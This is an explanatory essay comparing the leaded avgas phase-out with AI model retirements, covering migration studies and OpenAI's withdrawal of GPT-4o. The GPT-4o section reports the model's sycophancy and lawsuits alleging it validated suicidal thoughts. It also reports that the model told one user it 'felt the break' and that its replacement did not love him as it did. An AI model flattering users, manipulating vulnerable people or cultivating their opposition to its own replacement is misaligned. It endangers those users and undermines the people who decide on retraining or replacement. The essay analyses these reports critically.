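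A village that gets one fuel delivery a year gains about two deliveries from the two extra years, in the summers of 2031 and 2032. If it stores fuel for more than a year, its last leaded delivery would need to arrive in 2031 at the latest. The FAA therefore wants suppliers to have arrangements in place 24 months before the deadline, and to send the first large volumes of unleaded fuel to the places that can switch most easily.

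Many rural airports have only one tank and cannot empty it before switching fuels because flights have to continue. The FAA is considering a one-time allowance for these airports to blend unleaded fuel into the remaining 100LL. This is harder to justify than mixing fuels in one aircraft's tank, since every customer would receive a blend that might not meet either fuel's specification. Someone would have to test the blends before the FAA could approve the allowance.

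The extension adds little lead. Alaska uses about 8.5 million gallons of avgas a year, less than 5 percent of the national total. At the average lead content of 0.47 grams per litre, two years' supply contains

2 × 8.5 million × 3.785 × 0.47 ≈ 30 million grams

or 30 tonnes. The rest of the country burns that much lead in about five weeks. An extension limited to the place with the greatest need therefore costs far less than a general delay, which would add more than 300 tonnes a year.

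Congress chose the 2032 date before it had much evidence on how long Alaska would need. The same section of the Act requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to study the state's aircraft, routes and supply chains, the cost of switching, and a "reasonable time frame" for limiting 100LL. The GAO's report is due by May 2027, and it arranged a session with the Alaska Airmen's Association in Anchorage on 4 November 2026 to hear from pilots and aircraft owners. If the GAO concludes that 2032 is too early, Congress will have to decide whether to change the law.

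### Who pays for modifications?

Some aircraft may need engine modifications before they can switch, or may have to fly under tighter operating limits. The FAA does not yet know how many aircraft fall into this group, what the work will cost, or how owners, fuel companies and governments will share the bill. Ryan thinks openly admitting this uncertainty is an improvement on the January draft, though it doesn't help an owner who is trying to budget.

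Little of the public money available so far pays for new engine parts. Federal airport grants can pay for storage tanks and airport-owned trucks for unleaded fuel. Colorado gives aircraft owners tax credits towards certifying their aircraft for unleaded fuel, and gives airports grants for the transition. Boulder's airport has begun selling 94-octane unleaded fuel ahead of the state's 2030 phase-out timeline (Ryan, 2026, *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan*). Elsewhere, some airports and fixed-base operators subsidise the price of unleaded fuel, the supplemental type certificate or the mechanic's fee. These measures make switching cheaper for owners whose aircraft can already burn an unleaded fuel, but do much less for owners whose engines need new parts first.

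A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5 percent of the 175,000 active aircraft needed modifications costing $20,000 each:

8,750 × $20,000 = $175 million

A charge of 20 cents a gallon on current avgas sales would raise $36 million a year and cover this cost in about five years. Half of the estimated harm from leaded avgas, as calculated earlier in this comparison, is $500 million a year. On those figures, paying for every modification would cost much less than delaying the phase-out by one year. If all the aircraft certified only for 100-octane fuel needed the same work, it would cost about $1.5 billion, which would be worthwhile only if it avoided at least three years of delay.

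If nobody shares the cost, some owners will stop flying. Older single-engine aircraft are often worth less than $45,000, and few owners would spend $20,000 to keep using one. Such an aircraft could technically switch, but its owner would be little better off than an owner whose engine had no approved fuel.

### A county and a state that moved first

Santa Clara County in California ended sales of leaded fuel at its two airports, Reid-Hillview and San Martin, on 1 January 2022, without waiting for a 100-octane substitute. The airports were probably the first in the country to stop, according to the county's *Sale of Leaded Aviation Fuel Ends at Reid-Hillview and San Martin Airports*. A study the county commissioned had estimated that ending lead emissions would raise the total lifetime earnings of children living near Reid-Hillview by $11 million to $25 million.

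The two airports sold 94-octane unleaded fuel, which Santa Clara County said was safe for about 68 percent of the piston aircraft of the type that used them. The county told pilots of the others to buy fuel elsewhere. Those pilots could still fly, with some inconvenience, but buying fuel elsewhere weakened the ban, because an aircraft that fills up with 100LL at another airport still emits lead when it takes off from Reid-Hillview. If local aircraft resemble the national fleet, those that can use 94-octane fuel burn only about 30 percent of the avgas. The ban would then have removed at most about 30 percent of the lead, and less if some pilots of these aircraft bought 100LL elsewhere.

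AOPA and several local pilots and businesses complained to the FAA in October 2022 about Santa Clara County's ban on leaded fuel sales. In March 2025 the agency ruled that the ban violated conditions the county had accepted with about $6.8 million in federal grants between 1983 and 2011, as AVweb's *FAA Sides With AOPA Et Al On Santa Clara 100LL Ban Complaint* reported. It gave the county 30 days to produce a plan for lifting the ban. The county appealed, and leaded sales had still not resumed more than seven months later, according to AVweb's *FAA Grants Santa Clara Extension on Illegal 100LL Ban*.

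The FAA dismissed one of the complaints, which concerned pilots who wanted to fuel their own aircraft with 100LL at the airports, because no local noncommercial operator had ever applied for a permit to do so (AOPA, *FAA rules avgas ban violated grant assurances*). Perhaps nobody applied because pilots expected a refusal, or because buying fuel at another airport was easier than the complaint implied. This kind of ban is much easier to live with when neighbouring airports still sell leaded fuel. If every airport in the region had stopped selling it at once, aircraft that needed 100 octane could not have refuelled there.

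California has banned the sale of leaded avgas statewide from 1 January 2031, the day after the federal protection under Section 770 expires. Unlike the federal target, the state ban does not depend on the FAA finishing a regulation. An owner in California whose aircraft still has no suitable unleaded fuel would have to buy 100LL in another state, which may be practical near the border but not in San Francisco. The date could still move if the legislature amended the law or a court challenge succeeded.

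### One supplier of lead

All these deadlines depend on refiners being able to keep buying TEL. The only company that supplies it to the American market has indicated that it will eventually stop production. The FAA warns that the remaining potential sources could leave the United States relying on China.

European rules add to the uncertainty about supply. The European Union put tetraethyl lead on the authorisation list of REACH, its main chemicals law, in 2022, and since May 2025 companies there have needed specific permission to use it. The rule does not apply to American refiners, but any fall in European demand would give the supplier less reason to keep producing it.

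If the supply of TEL ended suddenly, the 100LL already in the system would last roughly 9 to 18 months. Aircraft that could not switch would then lose their fuel despite Congress's protections, because Section 770 stops airports from restricting sales but does not require anyone to produce the fuel. Alaska's extension is especially vulnerable because, after 2030, someone would have to keep making leaded avgas for a market about a twentieth the size of today's, unless refiners had made enough in advance. The FAA therefore wants to coordinate the end date with the TEL producer.

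This risk also weakens the argument that waiting is safe for dependent owners. A late but orderly phase-out would suit many of them, but in each extra year the only supplier could leave before a replacement is ready.

### Progress by summer 2026

In summer 2026, 212 American airports sold an unleaded avgas, while about 3,200 sold 100LL. Progress was slower among airports in the federal airport plan, which are eligible for federal grants. Of these, 80 sold unleaded fuel and 2,741 sold 100LL.

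Even these figures overstate what is available to aircraft that need 100 octane, because most of the unleaded fuel on sale has a lower rating. Most owners of these aircraft could buy suitable unleaded fuel only at the four airports that sold G100UL.

If the remaining 3,000 or so airports all switched during the two years after Phase 2, about 125 would have to switch every month. That pace may be feasible, because once a suitable unleaded fuel is available, an airport with one tank can use up its leaded fuel and refill the tank with unleaded. Of the seven airports in one study that already offered unleaded avgas or were considering it, five used existing storage and pumps, one bought a new tank, and one bought a used fuel truck. But these airports had chosen to explore unleaded fuel early, so they may have had more spare equipment than most.

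The plan schedules most of the switching for the end, so a low count in 2026 does not show that the plan will fail. But most of the lead will remain until Phase 3 unless the aircraft that can switch do so sooner. The FAA sees flight schools as good candidates for switching early, because many of their trainers can already use an available unleaded fuel and their repeated take-offs and landings concentrate lead near the airport. A school that switched now would reduce its neighbours' exposure to lead without taking 100LL away from anyone who needs it.

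## Who depends on old AI models, and what happens when one is shut off?

Most software that depends on an old AI model could run on a newer one after a small change, but its owners often make that change only after the old model is shut off. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) estimated that 82 percent of migrations in a large sample of open-source projects happened after the shutdown date. A smaller group of users has built things on one version that do not transfer to its successor.

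### How software becomes tied to one version

A program that calls a model through an API sends the model's name with every request. In 94 percent of the migrations Kim examined, developers had to edit the source code, not just a settings file or documentation, which suggests they had written the name directly into the program. In 26 percent, they had to change it in three or more files.

The model's name can also be stored where the owner never looks. Many website plugins save the choice of model in a database, so a search of the code will miss it, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Other people choose a model once while setting up an automation tool. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of one such tool that existing workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. A small business with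 no programmer could depend on a model in this way.

Changing the model name may not be enough. Developers adjust their prompts, the written instructions they send to a model, until a particular version of the model responds as they want. Kim cites research in which prompts became substantially less accurate on another model until someone retuned them. The new model may also reject old settings. Many programs set the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, but Anthropic removed this setting from the October 2026 version of its API, so a request that includes it returns an error. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, costs less for the same amount of text, but it reasons before answering by default. Digital Matters warns that this can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older plugins.

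Fine-tuning makes a customer more dependent on a particular model. The customer gives the provider examples of the work it wants done, and the provider trains an existing model further on them. The fine-tuned model works only as long as the provider runs the base model. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts off every fine-tuned version, and customers have to fine-tune another one.

Some products are tied to one version of an AI model because they were tested or certified with it. US rules require the maker of a cleared medical device to seek new clearance for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Switching to another AI model could count as such a change. A public agency that had audited a system for fairness would have a similar problem, since the audit would provide little evidence about the new model's fairness. Few products of this kind are developed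 in public, so a study of open-source code will miss most of them.

### Why so many migrations come late

Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, for commits (saved changes) whose descriptions mentioned a retired model and words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down.

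Two graduate researchers then independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62 percent to be genuine migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of available models. False matches were more common before shutdown, so correcting for them raised the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72 to 82 percent, with an uncertainty range of 79 to 84 percent.

Many developers were weeks or months late. Only 9 percent of the late changes came within a week of shutdown, 27 percent within a month, and 55 percent within three months. Well-known projects were no quicker than obscure ones.

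A late migration does not always mean that something broke. Kim's abstract describes the late changes as coming after the application "had started failing", but the two readers classed only 40 percent of them as repairs to a working product. They classed 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying up. Some of these applications were probably no longer in use. If 82 percent of migrations were late and 40 percent of those were repairs, then

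0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33

so roughly a third of migrations followed a real failure. The true share may be higher, because a developer who fixes a fault does not always describe it.

The readers found 14 cases among 180 genuine migrations, or 8 percent, in which a failure went unnoticed because the software hid it. Code often catches an error and carries on, so a missing model may produce only an apologetic chat message or an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. That is harmless for a pet owner, but a medical or financial product that failed the same way could mislead people for weeks. Developers should therefore expect that retiring a dangerous model will cause some harm.

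The study is also limited to open-source projects, and companies with paying customers may watch for deadlines more closely than hobbyists do. But the study would miss abandoned projects, because they have no migration to count. GitHub restricts how many results a search returns, so Kim's totals for the busiest months are too low.

### How much work a migration takes

Most migrations were small. The table shows Kim's median figures for models that had already shut down.

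| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added | Late, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieves documents for the model to use | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The figure for fine-tuned models is based on only 62 cases. In the subset that the readers had checked, medians for the three heavier types ranged from 224 to 411 lines, so the gap between fine-tuning and the others may be smaller than it appears in the table. But prompt-only applications clearly require much less work, and a developer who needs to add only six lines can leave the old model.

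Writing the new code is also getting easier. About 43 percent of the matched commits credited an AI coding assistant as co-author, and OpenAI now tells customers that its coding agent, Codex, can migrate a project. Checking that the new model does the job is harder to automate, and few developers seem to try. Only 4.5 percent of commit messages mentioned a test suite for the model's behaviour. Perhaps most of these applications do simple work that any recent model can handle. Some may also have got worse at particular tasks without anyone noticing.

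Some developers prepare for retirements by adding an abstraction layer, which is software between the application and the model that makes it easier to swap models. Only 3 percent of migrations happened in projects that already had one. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller but no more timely. The medians do not support the claim that the fix is smaller, since projects with a layer added a median of 20 lines and those without added 8. Larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, which would explain the difference.

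Being unprepared for a retirement did little to change projects' behaviour. Of the 2,236 migrations whose messages named a destination, 8 percent went to a different provider, and the share was about the same whether or not anything had broken. Another 16 percent added a second provider but kept the first. Kim also found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. They were late 73 percent of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement. They did fix the later ones sooner, after a median of 22 days instead of 45.

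### How much notice helps

Anthropic's minimum notice before retiring a model is 60 days. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but it has given only 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. OpenAI usually promises six months, but by November 2026 it had added image models to the group that gets only three. Google publishes an earliest shutdown date when it releases a model and sets the actual date later. Resellers can give less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, gives customers 14 days, though it may adjust this for models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

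In August 2026, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if safety or compliance forced it to retire a model early, but the November version of its page omits this promise. Anthropic's page lists no exception to its 60-day notice period, so it is unclear what its customers should expect if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A shutdown notice also has to reach the right person. Providers email the owner of the account that uses the model, who is sometimes a contractor who has since left. Several developers in Kim's sample learned of a retirement only when their requests failed. Anthropic tells customers who use its models through a cloud platform not to rely on email notices. OpenAI's API now includes a shutdown date that software can look up, but this helps only developers who think to check it. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses so that the running program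 would receive it.

Customers who got longer notice were less likely to migrate late. Kim estimated that 89 percent of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66 percent for OpenAI's. Using logistic regression, a method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a number, Kim found a coefficient of −1.36 on the logarithm of the notice period. This means that doubling the notice would cut the odds of a late migration (the late share divided by the on-time share) by about 61 percent.

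Anthropic gave 60 days' notice for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86 percent of the migrations were late. Extending the notice to a year should give

odds at 60 days = 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.14

odds at 365 days = 6.14 × (365/60)^(−1.36) ≈ 0.53

late share at 365 days = 0.53 / 1.53 ≈ 35 percent

In August 2025, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an interface for building chat assistants, on 26 August 2026. About 14 percent of the migrations were late, well below the predicted 35 percent.

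The kind of change involved may explain part of the gap. Developers leaving the Assistants API had to rewrite part of their application rather than just replace a name, and Kim thinks this may have encouraged them to plan. OpenAI also gave them more than a year's warning, saying in March 2025 that it intended to close the interface in 2026.

The data also stop too soon. Kim's search ended in September 2026, about five weeks after the Assistants API closed at most, and across the whole study only 27 percent of late changes came within a month. If the same pattern holds here, the 14 late migrations in every 100 would eventually grow to 14 / 0.27 ≈ 52, alongside the 86 that were on time:

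52 / (52 + 86) ≈ 38 percent

This is close to the prediction. The correction is rough, because people leaving the Assistants API may have been quicker than average, but 14 percent is almost certainly too low.

A year's notice probably helps, but there is little sign that an extra month or two would. Five OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice had late shares between 59 and 97 percent, averaging 77. Six Anthropic retirements with two to four months' notice averaged 89 percent. Kim's formula would predict about 58 percent at six months, so it looks too optimistic in that range. The comparison also can't separate the effect of notice from the effect of provider, because all the short notices came from Anthropic and all the long ones from OpenAI. Among the Anthropic retirements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had both the longest notice, 114 days, and the highest late share, 98 percent.

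### Firm dates and movable dates

Google, by contrast, kept changing the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In mid-2025 it listed the model's retirement from its cloud service as 5 February 2026. It later told developers that the model would shut down on 31 March, and in early March it moved the date to 1 June. In *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer asked whether the extension was real or a mistake in the documentation.

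Developers hardly reacted to any of these dates. From February to July they made between 23 and 29 relevant commits a week. The rate dipped slightly after the postponement became known and did not jump when the model shut down. By contrast, fixes rose to 25 times their earlier weekly level in the week after Anthropic shut off each of three models on its usual 60 days' notice.

Google's extension of the shutdown date may have spared developers a rush of emergency repairs. Kim estimated that 64 percent of Google migrations were late, a smaller share than for Anthropic. But Google had published the first date about a year ahead, so the longer warning could explain the difference just as well as the extension. Kim adds that Google may have shut the model down gradually, or that the sampled projects may not have relied on it much.

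The postponement gave developers about nine more weeks, and they made a little over 200 commits in that time, no faster than usual. Some of them avoided a failure. But if the model had been unsafe, everyone exposed to it would have faced the risk for two more months.

Customers may also put off switching models if deadlines are repeatedly extended. In mid-2025 Google's cloud documentation listed 17 June 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but Google later changed it to "not before October 16, 2026". In autumn 2026 Google deprecated an image model without announcing a shutdown date. An aircraft owner who expects the FAA's 2030 target for phasing out leaded avgas to slip has a similar reason to wait.

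### The mass shutdown of October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced the largest set of retirements so far. On 23 October it would shut off GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first version of GPT-4o and several reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini. The set consisted of 11 base models and six groups of fine-tuned ones, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI said it was retiring them to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model, and did not call any of them unsafe.

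Customers objected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One said many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time fine-tuning the deprecated models. Another planned to move to Mistral, a French developer, or to Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

The announcement was also hard to follow. A separate correction explained that OpenAI was not retiring a model used for searching text. The list included a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already shut down in March. OpenAI's deprecations page still had a sentence from 2023 saying that fine-tuned models would not be affected, which applied only to earlier retirements. A customer who searched the page for "fine-tuned" could easily have thought it applied to this one too.

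One speech model in the same announcement was due to shut down in July, but customers complained that the newer version did not follow instructions properly. The model disappeared from the list and then came back, and one customer went to another provider. OpenAI's August page recorded the July shutdown as complete, but its November page listed the model as available until January 2027. Either OpenAI restored it or one of the pages was wrong.

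The October shutdown seems to have gone ahead on schedule. Four days later, Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era*, a report for a Brazilian technology magazine, that OpenAI had withdrawn the models. By 18 November they were no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Batista explained how to avoid failures but described no large outage. The lack of a reported outage is only weak evidence that little went wrong, because a broken plugin on a small website would not make the news.

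Nobody seems to have published a count of the applications that broke. OpenAI had given 184 days' notice, and in the earlier cases with similar notice, most migrations were late. If October followed the same pattern, more than half of the projects that needed to change missed the deadline.

### How many could not migrate?

Kim's sample contains only projects that did migrate, so it is not direct evidence on this question. Still, it suggests that most late projects could probably have migrated sooner. About 78 percent of the applications only sent prompts to a model, and half of those needed six or fewer new lines of code to migrate.

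Customers with fine-tuned models have a better claim. After October they could retrain on a version of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but OpenAI will shut those down on 14 January 2027, less than 12 weeks later. According to Digital Matters, that will leave no OpenAI model to retrain on. OpenAI is ending new fine-tuning for its remaining customers on 6 January. These customers will have to get the same results from a newer model using only instructions, or fine-tune a model elsewhere, perhaps an open-weight one.

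Even fine-tuned applications made up only 62 of the 3,931 migrations in Kim's data (1.6 percent), and developers found some way to move all 62. Counting researchers and makers of certified products would raise the share of users who cannot migrate, but that share is probably still only a few percent among open-source projects. Nobody has a comparable figure for hospitals, government agencies or large companies, where certification matters more. People who are emotionally attached to a model are a separate case.

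In aviation, by contrast, the aircraft that need 100-octane fuel are a large minority and probably burn most of the avgas. Dependent AI users may also account for a larger or smaller share of use than their numbers suggest, because one large customer could send more requests than thousands of small projects. The provider can measure this because it knows which accounts still call an old model and how often. Anthropic already lets customers export their own usage by model. Before retiring a model, a provider could ask the heaviest remaining users what is stopping them from switching. Those who had missed the emails would need only a reminder, since they could just as easily miss a later deadline.

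## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it restored the model within days because users protested. In February 2026 it went ahead with the withdrawal, although thousands of people objected again. Many had grown attached to the model's warmth, and plaintiffs in a series of lawsuits blame that warmth for delusions, suicides and a murder.

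### From launch to retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI trained updates to it on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this method can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back one update because it was too flattering. According to press reports summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, an internal team had warned about the update, but managers cared more about how often users returned. The restored version was still sycophantic.

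On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. After users protested, it brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers only. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

In September ChatGPT began sending some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This reduced the risk from GPT-4o without withdrawing it, but subscribers could no longer be sure which model was answering them. In October Altman acknowledged that GPT-4o was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He also promised to keep it available to paying adults, The Decoder reports.

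On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models had a better personality and settings for warmth. It did not mention safety. But according to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

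Individual users got 15 days' notice. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access through the API for much longer.

| Form of access | End date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
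| Custom GPTs, business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, first dated version | 23 October 2026 |
| API, remaining dated versions | Due 14 January 2027 |

Some users tried to rebuild their companion through the API, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They could not keep quite the same model. Developers had been able to use the version that ran in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI never released a dated copy of it. In August 2026, the newest dated version available was from November 2024. Anyone with some technical skill could still talk to this closely related model, presumably without ChatGPT's routing.

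### What the lawsuits can show

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that these suits allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

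Other suits allege harm to people who were not using the model. One alleges that GPT-4o pushed a troubled man to kill his mother and then himself. In another, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman says her former boyfriend used it to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients.

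San Francisco Superior Court (2026) grouped 12 of the cases in February so that one judge could handle them. It did not decide whether any of the allegations were true. By 1 December the group had 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the families were still fighting them in court. A separate suit over the murder is in federal court. In April a judge there refused to dismiss it or pause it for related cases in the state courts, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

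State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight others in October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) lists sycophancy among many complaints in the October suits, alongside dangerous medical advice and the collection of children's data. These suits are about OpenAI's products in general, so they add little to the case against GPT-4o.

OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgement, arguing in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that the first filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

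The number of lawsuits is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models. *OpenAI faces 4 wrongful death lawsuits*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, may be discussing suicide. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot told them, and GPT-4o was the default for most ChatGPT users for 15 months. The roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion that the Human Line Project, a support group, has collected are weak evidence for the same reason. Most involve GPT-4o, but so did most conversations with ChatGPT during much of that time.

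*Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes messages between GPT-4o and Austin Gordon, 40, from his family's lawsuit. Gordon felt he had "lost something" when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. After OpenAI restored the old model, it told him that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not love him as it did. Gordon later killed himself. The messages show the model deepening a vulnerable man's attachment and turning him against its replacement, but they cannot prove that he would have lived without GPT-4o.

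### Were the newer models safer?

OpenAI's own tests favoured GPT-5. At the launch, the company reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In October 2025, clinicians working with OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39 percent fewer undesirable answers about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, and 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm.

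The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, got the opposite result that month. It gave both models the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and drug use, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had tested GPT-5 through the API, without the additional safeguards in ChatGPT.

A gap of 11 answers is about 9 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But the test provides no evidence that GPT-5 was safer on requests of this kind.

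Both sets of results may be right, because they measure different things. A model can be better at recognising a delusion and still give a dangerous answer to a single direct question. Most of the lawsuits describe harm that built up over weeks or months of conversation, which is closer to what the clinicians examined. Their comparison came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result. But The Decoder notes that GPT-4o also proved especially prone to sycophancy on Spiral-Bench, an independent test that simulates long conversations with a suggestible user.

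OpenAI's decision to route emotional conversations away from GPT-4o is further evidence that the company thought its newer models handled them better. On balance, moving a vulnerable user to a newer model probably reduced the risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

### How many people still used it?

OpenAI did not explain which users its 0.1 percent referred to. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users:

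0.001 × 100 million = 100,000

OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in late February. If the percentage referred to them, the answer would be nine times higher:

0.001 × 900 million = 900,000

The lower figure is probably too low, because it implies that only about one in nine weekly users opened ChatGPT on a given day, which seems few for such a popular product. A few hundred thousand is a reasonable guess.

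Protesters reasonably called the percentage misleading because it counted free users, who could not select GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had the choice. The percentage also leaves out people who used the model only occasionally. But excluding free users does not change how many people chose GPT-4o each day, and even 2 percent would be a small minority.

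### What the protesters asked for

Wu collected 61,846 original posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them into categories Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 27,560 made a specific demand. The table shows the shares within those two groups. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one post could give several reasons or make several demands.

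| Reason | Share | Demand | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and emotional continuity | 37% | Explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Style and quality of the answers | 31% | Restored or continued access | 42% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | An end to routing and other interference | 21% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | More control over the choice of model | 20% |
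| Public or ethical value | 25% | An end to stigma against users | 13% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Other | 2% | Fairer notice and replacement | 12% |

Fairly few posts demanded a better transition, including more notice, and only 2 percent of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. For most of the people posting, a few more months would only have postponed the loss, but extra time can solve the whole problem for a developer who has code to rewrite.

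The demand for accountability was partly a response to how OpenAI had behaved. At the GPT-5 launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. In November 2025, a member of its technical staff wrote publicly that the model was "insufficiently aligned" and expressed hope that it "dies soon".

The study describes committed campaigners better than it describes GPT-4o users in general. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, at most about 6 percent of the people who still chose the model each day. Each account posted almost ten times on average, so a few frequent posters could shift the percentages. People who switched without complaint would not have used the hashtag, and neither would many who used the model privately for comfort.

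The classification is also provisional. Wu checked the reasons by comparing the labels that five AI models and one person gave to a sample of 200 posts, but nobody has yet checked the demands this way. Agreement on the six main reasons ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high enough to show that emotional continuity was a common reason, but too low to rank it reliably against reasons a few points behind.

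### Who could not move, and who would not?

A subscriber who used GPT-4o to draft stories or plan a working day could migrate to GPT-5.2, even if he liked the results less.

Some disabled users have a stronger claim. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) describes the model as a "cognitive bridge" for neurodivergent people. It cites a survey of 604 users in which none of those who relied on GPT-4o for accessibility said GPT-5.2 met their needs. Zero is hard to believe for such a varied group. The campaign ran the survey itself, and people who had adapted to the new model had less reason to answer. But some of these users may have lost an aid that worked for them, and OpenAI could have looked for them before the deadline.

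People who were attached to GPT-4o are harder to classify. Another warm chatbot may be enough for someone who wants a warm conversation, but no successor, however good, can replace GPT-4o for someone who wants to continue a relationship with that particular chatbot. By that standard, the second person cannot migrate, and no notice period would be long enough.

Attachment is therefore a real form of dependence, but it differs from an engine's need for octane in two ways. First, people can recover from a loss or form new attachments, though it may be painful, while an engine that needs 100-octane fuel will always need it unless someone modifies it. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, expected some users to grieve as they would for a friend. Second, attachment can grow while the model stays available, but another year of leaded fuel does not raise the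 octane an engine needs. Some people had time to leave GPT-4o during the six more months it was kept available, but others had time to become more dependent on it.

The most attached users may also have been those in most danger. The complaints by the Raine and Gordon families both describe dependence on GPT-4o before a death. The plaintiffs in the San Francisco cases argue that features such as memory, human-like mannerisms and constant agreement created the dependence that harmed them. But lawyers look for such cases, so the complaints cannot be used to estimate how often attachment leads to harm. In the movement's survey, only 1 percent of users said their social lives had got worse. That figure is probably too low, because people who had been badly harmed were less likely to join the campaign, and someone with a delusion may not recognise it.

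If the remaining users were no more vulnerable than ChatGPT users in general, then at OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent, roughly 150 to 1,350 of them might have been discussing suicide in a given week. If users attached to GPT-4o were at higher risk, as seems likely, the number would be several times larger. OpenAI could have checked whether they were at higher risk by comparing signs of distress among people who chose GPT-4o and similar subscribers who did not.

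### The case for keeping it

The users had good arguments. Many were adults who knew about the criticisms and still judged that the model helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Cases like his don't appear in lawsuits, which record only the people the model may have harmed. OpenAI had also encouraged the attachment. Altman repeatedly cited *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, as a model for the product.

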